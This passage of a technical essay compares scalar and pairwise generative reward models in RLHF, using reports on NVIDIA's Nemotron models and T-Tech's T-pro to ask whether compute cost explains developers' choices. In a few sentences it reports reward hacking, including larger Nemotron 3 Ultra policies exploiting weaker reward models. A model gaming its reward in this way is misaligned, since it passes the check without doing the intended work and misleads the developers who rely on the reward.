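A simplified case shows why. Let the policy choose among a fixed set of responses, with probabilities $\pi_i$ that depend on one adjustable number $z_i$ per response through the usual softmax formula. The effect of $z_i$ on the expected reward $J$ is

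$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is now the policy's average reward. Squaring these terms and adding them up gives at most $\sum_i\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$, the variance of the reward. The gradient can therefore never be longer than the standard deviation of the reward. If the policy's likely responses score 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902, each training step changes almost nothing, although the order is perfect.

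This result supports spacing rewards more widely, as win rates and ranks do. But a developer can also space out a scalar model's scores by rescaling them, and GRPO does this automatically. It gives scores of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 the same advantages as scores of 1, 2 and 3. So for GRPO, the size of the differences between scores matters much less than whether they reflect real differences in response quality.

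Tournament-GRPO includes one-response runs with and without division by the standard deviation. With a single overall mark as the reward, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, scored 35.95 after one pass and 37.38 after two. GRPO, which divides, scored 38.60 and then 32.14 with the same kind of mark. We would expect this pattern if small differences in reward slow learning without the division and the division amplifies noise, but one run of each is weak evidence.

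A judge's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy for reasons unrelated to variance. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter judge, each on responses from a different model, and all three became more accurate on the kind of responses they had trained on. Only the copy trained on the policy's own responses produced a better policy than the untrained judge did, with an average score of 43.4 in the mathematics competitions compared with 41.9. The other two copies led to scores of 41.1 and 40.4. All of the judges scored one response at a time, so the improvement required no extra calls during reinforcement learning.

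## What published production pipelines use, and the reasons they give

In technical reports on released models, two developers explain their choice of reward model in enough detail to test whether cost drove it. NVIDIA has trained its Nemotron 3 family of open models with pairwise generative judges since December 2025. T-Tech, a Moscow company that makes the Russian-language model T-pro, compares responses to create preference data and then trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the results. Only T-Tech fits the common belief that production still runs on Bradley-Terry models, but two developers are too few to show what most of the industry does.

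For other large developers, the evidence is older or less direct. Meta used a scalar reward model for Llama 3 in 2024, as did OpenAI for InstructGPT in 2022. DeepSeek has published a judge that scores several responses in one input, and researchers at Alibaba developed ArenaRL, but a research paper doesn't show that a company trains its main models the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the group sizes or comparison schemes they use for their current chatbots, or the reasons for their choice of reward models, so their choices aren't evidence for or against the cost explanation.

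If developers still use scalar models because they take less compute, we would expect them to give that reason when they choose one. We would also expect them to use pairwise comparisons mainly where they need few, such as in labelling data, and to switch to pairwise judges once there are comparison schemes that need less compute.

### Nemotron 3 Nano: 16 comparisons in a ring

NVIDIA used RLHF to improve the chat performance of Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 31.6 billion parameters and activates 3.2 billion per token. The judge for this stage started as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model that activates 22 billion parameters per token (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). It reads the conversation and two responses, reasons about both, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

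NVIDIA trained the judge by reinforcement learning, mostly on human preference data, and included each pair in both orders. The reward for a verdict was

$$R=-10F-|p_1-h_1|-|p_2-h_2|-|p_r-h_r|$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_r$ are the judge's two marks and ranking score, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_r$ are the correct ones according to the training data, and $F$ is 1 if the verdict breaks the required format and 0 if it doesn't. If the data has marks of 4 and 2 and a ranking score of 2, and the judge writes 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2.

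In each step of NVIDIA's RLHF, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. NVIDIA notes that comparing all pairs would take 120 calls per prompt and becomes "prohibitively expensive" for large groups. It instead uses a ring comparison, which takes 16 calls per prompt, or 2,048 per step rather than 15,360. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of position bias without extra calls.

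Judging takes a lot of compute in this case because the judge activates about seven times as many parameters per token as the policy. If each verdict were as long as a response, writing the verdicts for a ring of comparisons would take about seven times as much compute as writing the responses, and judging all pairs would take about 52 times as much.

A response's base reward is the average of its marks from its two comparisons. When the judge gives both responses in a pair the same mark, the ranking score $s_r$ breaks the tie:

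$$s_i \leftarrow s_i+(3.5-s_r),\qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j+(s_r-3.5)$$

If two responses each have a mark of 4 and the pair has a ranking score of 3, they end up with 4.5 and 3.5. The ranking score is a whole number, so it can't be 3.5, and the two responses always end up at least one point apart.

NVIDIA's version avoids much of the ring's statistical weakness because each comparison gives each response its own score, so there is no need to add up differences along the chain. The method is close to a single-response judge that scores each response twice, with a different neighbour for context each time. But a response's scores may still depend on its neighbours, and averaging two scores removes only part of the random error.

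During training, the policy's reasoning grew longer, although the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA countered this with an adjustment to the reward. For reasoning of length $\ell$, it calculates

$$w=1-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest in the group. It then subtracts the group's average $w$, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. It does the same for the length of the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get a further 0.5 if their base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA reports that this reduced verbosity by 30% without a loss of accuracy. A developer could apply the same correction to scalar rewards.

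NVIDIA chose the ring to reduce compute. It says it chose this judge because generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and reduce *reward hacking*, in which a policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Those are reasons to use a judge that reasons, but such a judge could also score one response at a time, so they don't specifically favour comparing pairs.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: all 120 pairs

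A few months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) described another NVIDIA model built on the same pretrained network in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They used the same preference data, a judge based on the same Qwen model, and the same formula for combining marks, again with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. However, they compared every pair of responses, citing the quality of the training signal.

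This stage lasted about 30 steps and used roughly 460,000 judgments. NVIDIA could have run the ring for 225 steps with the same number of judgments.

Each response now gets 15 marks instead of two. If the errors in the marks are independent, the error in the average falls by a factor of 2.7. If the true differences between responses are also as large as the typical error in a single mark, the share of the variation in rewards that would repeat in a second judging of the group rises from 67% to 94%. Averaging more marks doesn't reduce errors that the judge makes consistently.

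NVIDIA could also have spent the extra compute on more prompts. For the compute of one step that compares all pairs, it could run a step with the ring on roughly three to five times as many prompts. This estimate counts generation by the judge and the policy as well as the policy's training, and assumes that a verdict is between a fifth of the length of a response and its full length. A noisier reward on several times as many prompts might well train the policy better, particularly as the ring already captures two thirds of the variation in this example.

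Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 83.5 on ArenaHard 2.0 and Nemotron 3 Nano scored 67.7, but these scores don't settle the question because the two models also had different example answers and sequences of training stages. One of those stages was *distillation*, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to each token. In a separate test, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on the benchmark's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF raised it to 80.7. The student needed no pairwise judgments during the 52 distillation steps, although RLHF had produced one of its teachers.

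The same team saved compute in an earlier stage, which trains the model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as keeping an answer under 200 words. NVIDIA's previous Cascade model used a reward model alongside those checks. Yang and colleagues dropped it from this stage of about 180 steps, partly to avoid its computational overhead, because later stages would repair any damage to writing quality. They used the comparison scheme that required the most compute in a later stage of about 30 steps, where they couldn't do without a reward model.

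### Later Nemotron models

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used a pairwise judge only in the RLHF stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used one for the next model throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and in a separate RLHF stage at the end. The new judge could also follow written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide the model's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity.

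*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Using reasoning judges helped, but many failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and trained it on more data. This suggests that using a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may not be worth the compute it saves once the policy is good enough to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

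NVIDIA also used a generative judge for best-of-n selection when it created example conversations for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It sampled several responses to each prompt from GLM-5, an open model by another developer, and had the judge select the best one. This selection happens once, before training, so the number of comparisons matters less than in reinforcement learning.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two changes to the recipe. NVIDIA penalized long reasoning when training the judge, so that it would write fewer tokens per verdict. This penalty and a technique for predicting several tokens at once made training substantially faster. NVIDIA also replaced the ring with an anchor comparison, in which the judge compares every response with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model.

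The new judge saves compute on generating text, which is where a generative judge uses most of it. The change of comparison scheme is harder to explain by compute savings. For 16 responses, a ring and an outside anchor both take 16 calls, and NVIDIA gives no reason for switching. With an anchor, every response is compared with the same fixed response, so none gets a better mark because its neighbours happen to be weak. The anchor also exists before the policy starts generating, so the judge can mark each new response as soon as it is complete, whereas a ring has to wait for the neighbouring responses. The disadvantage is that each response gets only one mark from the 16 calls, instead of two.

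For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA uses the pairwise judge to train a specialist as well as the final model. It uses RLHF to train an "alignment teacher" that is good at chat, then distils this teacher and several others into the final model. The alignment teacher handles 20% of the prompts in one stage of distillation and 30% in the next, about 15,000 responses altogether. Each response needs one pass through the teacher and no judge calls. The student had already been through a round of RLHF, so distillation gives it further training on the judge's preferences.

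NVIDIA has kept a generative judge for its small models too. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a model for fast conversation whose answers and reasoning also grew longer during reinforcement learning. NVIDIA limited this growth by strengthening the length penalties in the part of training that uses the judge. Alternately tightening and loosening the penalties improved accuracy while keeping responses shorter.

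### T-pro 2.0: tournaments for labels, a scalar model for everything else

T-Tech compares responses only when making training data for its reward model. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes a knockout tournament between several language models' responses to the same instruction. T-Tech pairs models of similar size, and reasoning models with other reasoning models, to avoid lopsided pairs from which the reward model would learn little. A separate language model judges each pair in both orders, and T-Tech discards the pair if the verdict changes.

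T-Tech chose a tournament because comparing all pairs of responses takes a lot of compute. If each pair is judged in both orders, a tournament of 16 responses takes 30 judge calls for its 15 matches, while comparing all pairs takes 240.

It also gets more than 15 preference pairs from those matches. If A beats B in the second round and B beat C in the first, T-Tech adds "A is better than C" to the dataset without asking the judge. Each round adds $n/2$ preferences in this way, for a total of

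$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2 n$$

This method produces 32 pairs from 16 responses. The judge compares only 15 of them directly, and the other 17 are inferred. In one test, adding the inferred pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's average score on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2 from 53.3% to 58.7%.

Inferring pairs like this assumes that preferences never form a cycle. If C would have beaten A, T-Tech adds a false label. The data is for a Bradley-Terry model, which couldn't represent the cycle anyway, so the judge's mistakes are a bigger concern. One wrong verdict late in the tournament can produce several wrong labels.

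The reward model itself is Qwen3-32B with a scalar head and the standard Bradley-Terry loss. T-Tech then uses it at almost every later stage:

- It filters a collection that began with 14 million instructions, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of each source dataset.
- It chooses among eight responses to each of 468,000 instructions, which takes about 3.7 million scores. The selected responses become training examples.
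- For a smaller dataset of reasoning problems, it scores eight responses by a strong teacher model and eight by the student. T-Tech keeps the problems on which the teacher is moderately better, because the student has something to learn there but isn't out of its depth.
- It scores 16 responses to each of 100,000 instructions and picks the best and the worst. The student trains on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that learns from chosen and rejected responses without a reward model in the training loop.

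T-Tech had its reward model rank eight responses to each of a set of difficult Russian prompts. The responses it ranked first had a win rate of 92.7%, compared with 90.5% for the best of four other scalar reward models. The responses it ranked last had a win rate of 70.5%, compared with 74.4% or more for the others. T-Tech emphasises the gap between these two figures, which is 22.2 points for its own model and at most 14.7 for the others. The gap is a sensible measure for DPO, which uses both the best and the worst response. Best-of-n selection uses only the best response, so the advantage there is 2.2 points.

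### How well cost explains these choices

The reports from both companies give the following picture:

| Report | Preference model | Responses per prompt | Comparison scheme | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, December 2025 | Two-response generative judge | 16 | Ring | All pairs would be too expensive |
| *T-pro 2.0*, December 2025 | Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 8 or 16 | Knockout, only to create its training data | All pairs would be too expensive |
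| Yang and colleagues, March 2026 | Two-response generative judge | 16 | All pairs | Quality of the training signal |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, April 2026 | Generative judge that follows principles | 16 | Similar to Nano | Control over behaviour in areas such as safety |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June 2026 | Larger two-response generative judge | 16 | Ring | Policies exploit weaker reward models |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, October 2026 | The same kind of judge, with shorter reasoning | 16 | One anchor from another model | Faster training, for the shorter reasoning; none for the anchor |

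For the last three models, 16 is the group size in the main stage of reinforcement learning.

Both companies cite compute cost, as the explanation predicts, but they cite it as a reason to avoid comparing all pairs, not as the reason for choosing between a scalar model and a pairwise one. NVIDIA reduced the compute from quadratic to linear and kept its pairwise judge. T-Tech found a similar solution for its labels, then trained a scalar model without saying why it preferred that to a pairwise classifier.

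T-Tech's pipeline fits the prediction that developers use comparisons where they need few of them. It uses a large language model to compare responses once, then a scalar model for millions of evaluations. NVIDIA's pipeline doesn't fit, because it uses comparisons in reinforcement learning, where it has to repeat them at every step.

Compute is also a weaker reason for T-Tech's choice than it first appears. A knockout tournament finds the best of eight responses in seven comparisons, so selecting the 468,000 training examples would take about 3.3 million comparisons, slightly fewer than the 3.7 million scalar scores. Finding both the best and the worst of 16 responses takes 22 comparisons: eight to split them into winners and losers, seven to find the best of the winners, and seven to find the worst of the losers. At the lengths in the earlier example, a pairwise classifier would process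 about 1.5 times as many tokens as the scalar model to find the best of eight, and 2.3 times as many to find the best and worst of 16.

T-Tech probably had enough compute for that. Training a scalar model saved it from running a large generative judge millions of times, and a pairwise classifier would have saved most of the same compute. So saving compute is a good reason for T-Tech to train a small reward model that doesn't generate text, but a weaker reason for that model to read one response at a time.

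The evidence is also mixed for the prediction that developers adopt comparisons once low-compute schemes exist. Nemotron 3 Nano fits the prediction, since NVIDIA introduced its pairwise judge together with the ring, a scheme that reduced the compute required. Three months later, Yang and colleagues had the ring available but compared all pairs, though their short RLHF stage limited the total compute. NVIDIA also makes the GPUs that other developers have to buy or rent, so its use of 120 comparisons per prompt may be weak evidence of what a smaller company would do.

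### Scalar rewards fit the software

Most reinforcement learning methods need one number per response, which a scalar reward model supplies directly. To use a pairwise judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had to decide which responses to compare, how to turn verdicts into rewards, how to break ties and how to balance the order in which the judge saw the two responses.

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's framework for connecting training to many kinds of task, reflects the same assumption. *Nemotron 3 Nano* explains that a component of the framework computes the reward for a given response. A scalar model, a unit test and a program that checks a mathematical answer can all work this way, but an all-pairs comparison also needs the other responses in the group. The anchor comparison in Nemotron 3.5 fits this design much better, because the reward depends only on the response and a fixed text. This may be part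 of the reason NVIDIA switched, although the company doesn't mention it.

Still, software seems more likely to delay a switch from scalar reward models than to prevent it. The formula for Nemotron 3 Nano's base reward takes a few lines of code, and NVIDIA has published its judge. A company with a scalar pipeline and a small team may have more important work than replacing it, but a company that expects a real improvement in quality could switch without much trouble.

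### Scores that work across prompts

A scalar model can score a single response to a prompt, which makes it convenient for filtering data. To remove the worst 10% of each dataset in its collection of 14 million instructions, T-Tech needed a score for every example. With a pairwise judge, T-Tech would have had to generate or choose millions of reference responses for comparison. For this task, convenience explains the choice of a scalar model better than the number of comparisons does.

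The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. T-Tech describes its filter as selecting for prompt quality, which the loss doesn't train the model to measure. The scores may still be informative, because the same network scores every prompt and may have learned general signs of quality. But a low score might mean that the model gives low scores to everything in that subject.

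T-Tech's selection of reasoning problems is better justified, because it mainly depends on the difference between the teacher's and the student's average scores on the same problem, so any constant the reward model adds for that problem cancels out. A pairwise model could also make this selection by measuring how often the teacher's responses beat the student's. T-Tech also discards problems on which the student always scores very low, which does require comparing scores across prompts.

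NVIDIA's judge complicates this explanation further. It reads two responses together, but NVIDIA trained it to reproduce marks on a fixed scale from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 should therefore mean about the same thing for every prompt, apart from the influence of the other response, which gives its marks a clearer meaning across prompts than Bradley-Terry scores have. The advantage of a scalar model is that it doesn't need a second response, but neither does a one-response generative judge.

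During reinforcement learning itself, comparability across prompts matters much less, because GRPO uses only rewards relative to the group.

### How much accuracy a developer gives up

Developers would also keep scalar models if the alternatives weren't much better. The controlled experiments give this some support. Judges trained on the same data selected mathematical solutions almost equally well whether they saw one response or two at a time, although untrained judges gained more from comparison.

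The choice between scalar and generative reward models seems to depend on how large a model the developer has the compute to run. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared both types at different sizes on a set of preference benchmarks. Scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. If this pattern holds more widely, a scalar model is more accurate and uses less compute for developers who want a small reward model. For those who can run a large one, a generative model's written reasoning is worth the extra compute.

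This matches NVIDIA's choices well. Its first judge for Nemotron 3 had 235 billion parameters, and NVIDIA later switched to a more capable model because policies were exploiting the weaknesses of smaller models. T-Tech's choice of a 32-billion-parameter scalar model fits less well, since generative models had improved a good deal by that size.

The comparison is between models that generate text and models that don't, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from reading two responses together. NVIDIA's stated preference for generative judges over Bradley-Terry models doesn't show this either. A developer could accept both and still use a large judge that reads one response at a time.

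### Checkable rewards and rubrics

Much of what reward models were used for in 2022 no longer requires a preference model of any kind. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training after pretraining. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often written for a particular prompt, and a judge decides which of them a response meets.

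NVIDIA's Nemotron pipelines use RLHF for only part of their training. The main stage for Nemotron 3 Super covered 21 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, puzzles and the use of software tools. NVIDIA can check the results of most of these with a program or against a known answer. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, the four stages of instruction following, mixed tasks, RLHF and long documents took about 310 steps, and only the 30 RLHF steps used the pairwise judge. That total excludes the stages for programming and software engineering. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialist teachers, only a few of which used RLHF.

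Rubrics compete with preference models more directly, because they work on open-ended tasks. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that scoring each response separately suits rubrics better than comparing pairs. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1. A response that meets the first and third gets 4 of the 6 possible points, or 0.67, and one that meets the second and third gets 0.5. A developer can tell from these results that the first response is better, but couldn't tell which criteria either response met from knowing only that the first one won. Scoring separately therefore keeps more information, and it provides the single number that reinforcement learning needs.

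That argument assumes that the rubric contains the right criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that rubrics written in advance tend to cover what a good response should contain more than the faults it might have. Its method compares pairs of responses during training, uses the differences to add criteria to the rubric, and then computes the reward from the rubric.

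For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA combined rubrics with a pairwise judge in another way. The judge reads a response alongside the fixed response from Gemma and scores the former on each rubric. The reward is the average of those scores.

Developers now use more checkable rewards and rubrics, so fewer training steps call a preference model, and many developers may see little point in redesigning the one they have. This also weakens the argument that pairwise models take too much compute, because comparing responses in 30 steps of a long training run takes much less compute than comparing them in every step.
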